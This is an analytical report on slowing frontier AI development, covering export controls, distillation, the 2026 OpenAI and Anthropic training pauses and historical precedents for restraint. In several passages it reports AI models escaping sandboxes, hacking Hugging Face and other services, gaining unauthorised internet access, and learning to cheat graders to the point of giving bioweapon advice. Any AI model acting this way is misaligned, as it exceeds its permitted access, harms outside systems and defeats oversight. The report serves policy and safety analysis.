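What the United States would lose by slowing down depends on the size of its lead, so many people who favour pacing want to enlarge the lead first. Fist and colleagues think that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the American compute advantage above 100 to 1 and add several months to the lead. They say that countering distillation as well might, in the best case, extend it beyond two years. Anthropic, which competes with the companies that the chip controls hold back, calls the controls "incredibly successful". RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) is more measured, finding that export controls have substantially slowed China's progress by raising its costs. But it also finds that American officials took months to act when chips kept reaching China, and that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run.

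In autumn 2026, after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese customers, Zhipu reportedly postponed its next models for lack of compute. DeepSeek, meanwhile, was moving its software to Huawei's chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese chips were closing the gap in computing power and data transfer, though major bottlenecks remained. The controls may therefore slow China now but leave it less dependent on American chips later.

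Limits on distillation face a similar problem. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent and may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning from its models in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 per cent. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences.

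ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. It also points out that a coding model has to show users the code it writes, and a rival can test that code and train on it without seeing the reasoning behind it. Not every Chinese laboratory has to get past the defences, because once one developer has distilled an American model, others can distil from that developer (CNAS, 2026).

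China also has reason to see these measures as part of a race, and it has already responded to the 2022 chip controls with its own restrictions. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American companies are accusing China of theft over a technique the industry widely accepts. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese researchers already doubt that relying on distillation is wise, and suggests that American laboratories may regret cutting off their rivals.

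In the earlier illustration, cutting off distillation would make the follower independent, so it would close six months of the gap instead of three during a year in which the leader moves at half speed. But if the cut-off had first widened the lead to 13 months, the leader would end that year seven months ahead, compared with 3.5 if distillation had continued. The policy helps if the lead has time to grow before the slowdown begins and China doesn't find a substitute for distillation, such as its own experts.

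A larger lead would also help only if Washington were eventually willing to use it to slow down. When Qian, who studies AI development at the research organisation GovAI, visited Washington, several people told her that stricter controls would make the United States comfortable with slowing down. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. The policies she looked at implied that a larger lead was always better. A government that believes this could refuse to slow down with a two-year lead for the same reason it refuses with a seven-month lead.

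## Which limits on the pace are physical and which are chosen?

The companies decide from week to week how fast to go, whatever lead would satisfy Washington. Some limits on that decision slow them down, and others push them to go faster. The table classifies the main limits, several of which fit more than one class.

| Limit | Effect | Class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | Holds back | Physical in the short run | New factories, which take years |
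| Electric power | Holds back | Physical in the short run | New power stations and grid connections |
| Difficulty of research | Holds back | Mostly physical | New ideas, or lower standards |
| Fear of losing customers and staff | Pushes on | Strategic | Rivals slowing down too |
| Investors' expectations | Pushes on | Strategic and self-imposed | What rivals deliver and what the company promises |
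| Spending already committed | Pushes on | Self-imposed when signed, binding afterwards | Smaller commitments, made earlier |
| Law | Mostly holds back | Strategic for a company, self-imposed for a government | Legislation |
| A company's own safety rules | Hold back | Self-imposed | A decision by the company |

### Chips, power and research

OpenAI ran into a physical limit in September 2026. People were using Astra, its newest model, so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. No company can end a shortage like that quickly, because chip factories, memory factories and power stations take years to build.

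Over several years, though, supply depends on what companies order. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the newsletter that discussed its summer slowdown, also announced that the company had joined a data-centre project in Pike County, Ohio, of about 8 gigawatts, roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors. OpenAI was holding back some training for a few weeks while preparing for far more computing later.

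A chip shortage can also push a developer to keep ordering when it would rather wait, because the chips from a cancelled order may go to a rival.

Safety work needs the same chips as the rest of AI development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that automatically checks a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that the system needs about 20 per cent as much compute as the workload it monitors. If that workload already used every available chip, it would have to shrink by about a sixth to make room. The number of chips is a physical limit, but using a sixth of them for monitoring is a choice, and a competitor that skipped it would go faster.

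Part of the difficulty of research is a chosen limit, because it lies in checking the work, and a company can skip a check. The rest looks physical, since a chief executive can't order a hard problem to become easy. Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks called environments, which score the model's attempts. If a task has a flaw, the model may learn to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for roughly a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments.

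Anthropic later tested what skipping these checks might do by training a model on 80 environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and attack other systems, and it was willing to give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy the grader. None of the public models that Anthropic put through the cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly. There is a limit to how fast people can vet training tasks, but it slows only developers that choose to vet them.

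### Debts, shareholders and staff

A company chooses whether to sign a contract for chips or data centres, but once it has signed, it has to pay. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in the bank and owes $1 billion a month on its contracts. If a pause cut its income to $0.8 billion a month, it would lose $0.2 billion a month and its money would last ten months. If it owed $1.3 billion a month instead, its money would last only four. After that it couldn't afford to wait any longer, but it would have created that constraint by signing the larger contracts.

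Shareholders can't demand repayment as lenders can, but they can sell their shares or replace the management. Anthropic became exposed to this pressure on 19 November 2026, when it went public, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. By the end of the month it was worth about $1.3 trillion. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

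Investors did not necessarily like the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its share indexes that same day, which forced funds that track the indexes to buy. The post also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

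That disclosure is better evidence than the share price. Investors put $81 billion into a company that had told them it was delaying a training run by more than a month. They evidently found a delay of that length acceptable, but nobody had asked them to accept a year-long delay.

Some large companies seem content not to lead. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and have other sources of income, so they lose less by staying behind than a company whose only product is its models.

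Competition for staff can favour caution as well as speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is praising his own strategy and gives no figures, but OpenAI did have reason to worry about losing cautious people. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, by mid-August, its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had previously held safety roles had all recently left.

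### Laws and company rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires, but OpenAI can rewrite the framework. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew an earlier pledge to pause. Its new policy lists public safety goals that are explicitly "no hard commitments", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The goals still have some force, because Anthropic has said missing them would reflect poorly on the company.

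A law could hold every American developer to the same rule. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the states have so far done more than Congress to regulate AI. OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, its law on frontier model safety, to require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents during training. Anthropic and several other companies signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic presented all their pauses in 2026 as their own decisions.

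### What OpenAI stopped

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely restart.

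On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The break-in was one reason for the pauses. Another was that OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra, which took no part in the break-in, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

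The large run restarted on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. By then, OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the Critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. It launched the model in early September, after delaying parts of its development and release for several weeks while it strengthened those safeguards. The company says that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either.

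The next pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning on its frontier models and the use of those models inside the company. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI closed the gaps and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during the pause.

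Without the pause, OpenAI would probably have gone on training with those flaws in place, so the 11 days improved safety somewhat, though outsiders can't easily tell how much. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found different weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

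OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October. A rival that had paused to match it could have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's summer pause had similar causes. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, stopped training such models in higher-risk environments. By 31 August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, though some environments still needed human review or better monitoring.

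Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a pause. So for part of the summer, OpenAI and one of its closest rivals were both pausing some training, which put each at less of a competitive disadvantage.

Neither company stopped everything. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from early September, notes that Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5.1 and that OpenAI was about to release Astra. Its author thinks Fable 5.1 had probably finished training some time before. If so, a company can keep releasing models for a while after it halts training, and customers may notice nothing until it runs out of finished models. A pause of a few weeks is therefore weak evidence of how many customers a longer one would drive away.

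Anthropic had accepted a longer delay earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the best sign in 2026 that a company can give up a commercial advantage for months. But Anthropic delayed the model's release, which need not slow the development of the next one.

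The pretraining delay slows the pace more directly, and Anthropic says no incident prompted it. The company postponed the start from November to January to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. It has moved dozens of engineers from expanding capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees will follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the lost time.

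Anthropic has set two other limits on its own pace. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. However, it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it already had new models to sell.

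Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company also decides for itself which research falls under the 14-day rule. The blog's author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

In early December, Anthropic was holding back its next large model, while OpenAI had been training again for two months. OpenAI was calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but its *People must remain in control of the future* also says that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI".

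### Did they pause for safety?

Siegler lists three explanations that cynics might offer for the summer slowdown. The companies might want to shut out smaller rivals or cut spending before going public, or they might be short of compute.

The first explanation fits the companies' calls for regulation better than it fits the pauses, because a law can burden a small competitor, while a company that stops its own training leaves everyone else free to continue. Saving money is not very convincing either, because a developer that has already committed to paying for chips saves little by leaving them idle. OpenAI was also joining the Ohio project at the time.

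A shortage of compute could make a pause in training attractive, since it would free chips to serve customers. But OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, shortly before heavy use of Astra led it to turn away new Pro subscribers. A company that had paused to save chips would have been more likely to keep that run on hold. The shortage may have made the second pause, in late September, easier for OpenAI to accept.

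Legal exposure is harder to rule out. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. It would have struggled to explain itself in court if its models had broken into another company's systems while training went on unchanged. The White House was also planning to vet frontier models before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration it would delay Astra. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention liability, but a company worried about lawsuits would have little reason to bring it up.

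Even if OpenAI paused to avoid lawsuits, the pause is evidence that companies have some choice about the pace, because slowing down was the better business decision, at least for a few weeks. The motive matters more for predicting what companies will do next. A company that pauses to avoid lawsuits will probably resume when its lawyers are satisfied, even if its alignment researchers are not.

### How long could a pause last?

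Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. Axios reports that she argued laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and that pacing does not mean a fixed delay. Enough time might be two weeks to repair a sandbox, or years if nobody could work out a model's aims.

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A complete six-week stop would halve the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival. OpenAI's two halts to training added up to less than four weeks. Anthropic's current delay is longer, but much of its research continues. Both companies have given up part of a lead for safety, but neither has shown that it would keep waiting while a rival overtook it.

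The pauses also look small compared with the acceleration in AI development. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. But the stop would also lose as much progress as the company used to make in twelve weeks.

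Most of the pauses of 2026 also followed an embarrassing failure, so customers, staff and officials could see why the company had stopped. A developer that wanted to wait a year because of a danger nobody had seen yet would find it harder to persuade them. Anthropic has come closest to trying this, and Amodei says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it extends the delay, it will have to explain to its new shareholders why it is still waiting while OpenAI trains.

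## Have states and scientists held back powerful technologies before?

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and both companies planned to resume afterwards. Some people think no pause can last much longer, because whatever can be built will be built. This is a form of technological determinism, the theory that technology follows its own course and takes society with it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

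Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, and often more than once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. They have a stake in the conclusion, since their company, Mechanize, sells automation.

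Cases where people independently invent the same thing show that one inventor's absence rarely matters, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when nearly everyone with the skill decides to stop. Useful inventions can also arrive late. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

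Barnett and colleagues also concede more than their title suggests. They accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and deny only that anyone can permanently give up one that brings quick, overwhelming advantages. Their position is therefore compatible with taking five more years for alignment research.

### The bomb that Germany wasn't building

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. They had good reasons. German scientists had made the first discoveries and, according to HistoryNet, had started uranium research two years before the Americans. They had also quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for a reactor, after the Allies damaged it.

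The Germans had concluded by late 1942 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail. Their research went on, but they never organised it on an industrial scale, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Allies were unaware of this. They knew that Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, was working for the Nazis, and they judged the danger by what he might achieve.

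General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Two Italian physicists told its officers that a German bomb would take at least a decade, but they had done no atomic research for Germany and were guessing. In November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, went through papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

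The United States kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany surrendered in May 1945. It carried out the first test in July and dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, said over dinner that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Rotblat had thought he was working to stop the Nazis.

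Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, which made a public argument less likely.

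The Manhattan Project began when building the bomb looked strategically necessary, and it continued after it no longer did. By then its leaders had found other uses for the bomb, one of which helped start the next arms race. Stalin had a small atomic programme during the war and turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then tried to predict how many ICBMs the Soviets would have, and many Americans came to believe that their country was falling dangerously behind.

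| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | Period it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |

The first two figures come from a 1968 paper by the intelligence official Howard Stoertz, part of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The 1960 forecast was at least five times too high, and even the September 1961 figure was somewhat high. The Soviets deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers at one complex.

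American analysts could follow Soviet test flights, so they knew the missile worked, but they couldn't see the factories or most of the territory where launch sites might be. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in early 1961 that his analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat was too serious to leave them out. The analysts reasoned that the Soviets could build many missiles and had every reason to, so they probably would. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting.

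The mistake lasted because the analysts thought the Soviet Union was vast and secretive enough to hide launch sites, so they didn't treat their failure to find them as evidence that there were few. This was sensible, but it meant that almost nothing short of photographs could prove the forecast wrong. Better evidence in 1961 suggested that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one.

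Military interests may have mattered too. The Air Force, which would operate America's long-range missiles, often gave higher estimates than the CIA, and the Army often gave lower ones. The CIA (1975) says this disagreement began with the estimates of late 1959. Even after the correction, the Air Force's intelligence chief insisted that the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963 (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961, footnote). The other agencies expected 75 to 125. By October 1963, American intelligence counted 105 to 120 deployed.

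John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap", the claim that the United States trailed the Soviet Union in missiles. As president he learned that the United States was ahead, but his administration still planned a force of about 1,000 new ICBMs. The Soviets then built faster, and by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the Americans.

*Are you really in a race?* treats both the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up as sprints that began with a mistake. Two cases can't show how often such alarms are false, and the hydrogen bomb is a counterexample. In 1949 a panel of American scientists advised against developing it, and President Truman overruled them. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on. The American analysts assessing Soviet missiles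 in 1957 could measure demonstrated capabilities but had to guess at intentions, and anyone judging China's AI plans now is in much the same position.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. The rules required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and still banned a few experiments.

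Any good molecular biology laboratory could have broken the moratorium, and the first to publish might have made its name. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the moratorium relied on a small profession whose members knew what their rivals were doing. Nobody is known to have broken it in the seven months before the conference. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The prospect of profit soon made these rules harder to keep. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

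The NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, after the feared harms had not appeared. The biologists had given up some months of work and accepted slower experiments for a few years while they found out how dangerous the technique was. Supporters of pacing ask AI companies for something close to this. But the biologists who agreed to wait had hardly any investors, and Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, was not founded until 1976.

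### Cloned and edited children

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, some people thought cloned humans would soon follow. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that until 2002 WIRED magazine regularly told readers that human cloning was the future and they should get used to it. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person.

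A well-equipped fertility clinic could try to clone a human. Many countries forbid it, but the United States has no federal ban, a 2005 United Nations declaration against it isn't binding, and no international body inspects clinics. Revulsion and the threat of professional disgrace have been the main deterrents. There has also been little temptation, since cloning often fails in animals and few people want a cloned child. Barnett and colleagues add that a country would need decades, if not centuries, to gain a competitive advantage from cloning, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence that countries will hold back a powerful technology.

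Editing the genes of embryos offers more, because it might prevent disease or, one day, produce healthier or cleverer people. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that using edited embryos for pregnancies would be irresponsible until the technique was safe and society broadly accepted it. Despite this, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced three years later that he had edited the embryos of twin girls in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. He had worked largely in secret, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace counts embryo editing as a case of restraint without any explicit agreement between countries, because governments barely pursue it even though it could make them more competitive.

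### Missile defences

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which each gave up the right to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could keep two defended sites, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptors at each. If either side had built a nationwide defense, the other would have responded by building more missiles. A country that felt protected might also have been more willing to strike first.

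Only the two signatories could have broken the treaty, and each watched the other with satellites, which the treaty protected from interference. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviets denied the breach until 1989 and then agreed to dismantle the radar. Turning one illegal radar into a national defence would have taken years, so Washington had time for a long dispute.

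The treaty lasted 30 years. In 2002, after giving the required notice, the United States withdrew so that it could build defences against smaller states such as North Korea. By then the technology had improved and Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

### The biological weapons ban

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

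President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers doubted that germs were of much military use to a country with nuclear weapons, and some feared that American research would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention later extended the ban to every state that joined. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but permits work on vaccines and other peaceful uses. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

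Around 1973 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and hid much of its biological weapons work there. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. They turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons and genetically engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics.

In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviets blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviets of breaking the convention but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, revealed the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. American and British teams visited four of the programme's sites in 1991, and the following year President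 Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach and ordered an end to the work. Foreign inspectors never got into Russia's military laboratories, and the American government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, has said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. Nixon had kept his word, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave him no way to prove it. A ban without checks lets a country cheat in secret and gives an honest country no way to reassure a suspicious one.

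This is the strongest historical case against relying on promises. The Soviet Union broke a treaty it had helped to write, and hid a workforce the size of a town for more than 15 years. Yet the United States didn't restart its own programme when it learned the truth. It still had its nuclear deterrent, so the Soviet Union had gained little it could use. If AI gave a country that cheated a decisive strategic advantage, an honest country might be unable to recover after discovering the breach.

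### What a list of cases can prove

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them, including nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet version of the internet and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Grace's list has more everyday examples. For instance, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

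Maas and Grace went looking for cases of restraint, so their count doesn't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. If people had tried to hold back 200 technologies, 160 successes would be remarkable, but if they had tried with 5,000, the same number would suggest that restraint usually fails. Barnett and colleagues instead select failures, citing Catholic monarchs' censorship of the printing press, Britain's attempt to stop the export of industrial machinery, and American controls on encryption in the 1990s.

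Many of the successes may also have had little to do with restraint. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost to petrol ones partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but electric cars also had a short range because of the batteries of the day. He calls his essay an initial primer and says many of the cases need more analysis. The research group AI Impacts keeps a similar list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, and had investigated only three of the cases in which it thought concern about harm had outweighed the temptation to pursue the technology.

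In reply to part of this criticism, Maas reasonably argues that his list of abandoned technologies may be too short, because people remember the weapons that countries built, while abandoned plans end up in footnotes or leave no record. He also notes that people tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

Nuclear weapons allow a fairer count, because historians have recorded the failures as well as the successes. According to Maas, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Ten countries are generally thought to have built a bomb, and one of them, South Africa, gave its bombs up. Roughly 70 per cent of the programmes therefore ended without a bomb, which is evidence against the idea that countries always build what they can. But many of the countries that stopped could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection,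 and none of the leading powers stopped. The count therefore gives some hope that a technology can be kept from spreading, but much less that the leaders can be persuaded not to build it.

### Why some restraint lasted

Five conditions helped in at least some of these cases. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Human cloning | Biological weapons | Missile defences | Advanced AI |
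|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low commercial or military value | At first | Yes | For nuclear powers | With 1970s technology | No |
| Visible facilities | No | No | No | Yes | Data centres only |
| Few suppliers | Few skilled laboratories | No | No | Two states | Yes, for the best chips |
| Moral revulsion | Some fear | Strong | Strong | No | Weak |
| Available substitutes | Safer experiments | Other fertility treatments | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear deterrence | Partial |

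The comparison between AI and technologies that were held back is weakest on commercial value. Maas observes that unilateral restraint has been easier when a technology needed years of work before it earned anything, whereas AI companies can sell each new model on the way to AGI. People have sometimes passed up very large gains. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering to cool the planet could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of that amount, and nobody has done it. But no company could have kept most of that money, which AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show people resisting a real temptation. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value of their systems.

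Grace would answer that a system likely to destroy its makers has no value to them, however profitable earlier systems were. On this view, they need only recognise that building it is against their own interests, rather than resist a temptation. That works if the people in charge believe in the danger before they build the system, but they currently disagree about it.

The large data centres that train frontier models are about as easy to spot from orbit as the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it is harder to judge what goes on inside them. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, just as Biopreparat's laboratories could pass for vaccine research facilities. Work on better algorithms is harder still to detect because it doesn't need its own building.

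Of the comparisons with earlier technologies, the supply of chips gives the most hope that AI can be restrained. Anyone with a brewery's equipment can grow bacteria, but only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. A government that controlled those suppliers would have a kind of control over AI that nobody ever had over germs. That control weakens as China builds its own chip industry and as better algorithms get more out of each chip.

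A taboo on AI would have little revulsion to build on, because hundreds of millions of people already use AI and many like it. Taboos work best early, before people have built careers in a field, and they can collapse quickly. AI Impacts reports that scientists rarely published on geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and that the number of papers then grew more than twentyfold within two years. Accidents can also create taboos. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to pauses of only a few weeks.

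Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job for nearly the same price, but that nothing else would do what fully autonomous AI could. Partial substitutes exist, such as narrower systems that design drugs or help programmers without running whole projects alone. The more of AGI's value these tools can supply, the less tempting AGI will be, but Barnett and colleagues expect them to supply too little because a tool still needs a person to use it.

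Restraint may also have to work better for AI than it has for past technologies. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount built. Two nuclear power plants, for example, produced about twice as much waste as one. A rule that stopped most projects therefore prevented most of the harm. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment affected a few children and their families, and the norm against such experiments survived. If a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, then one developer breaking a similar norm for AI would put everyone at risk.

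## Could rivals agree to slow down and check each other?

If one hidden project could endanger everyone, an agreement on AI needs far better ways to check that each party is complying than the Biological Weapons Convention had. How hard this verification would be depends on what the parties have promised to limit.

### What an agreement could limit

A limit on releasing new models would be the easiest kind for governments to verify, because a company can't sell a model to the public in secret. But it wouldn't slow work on unreleased models, which might help build their successors.

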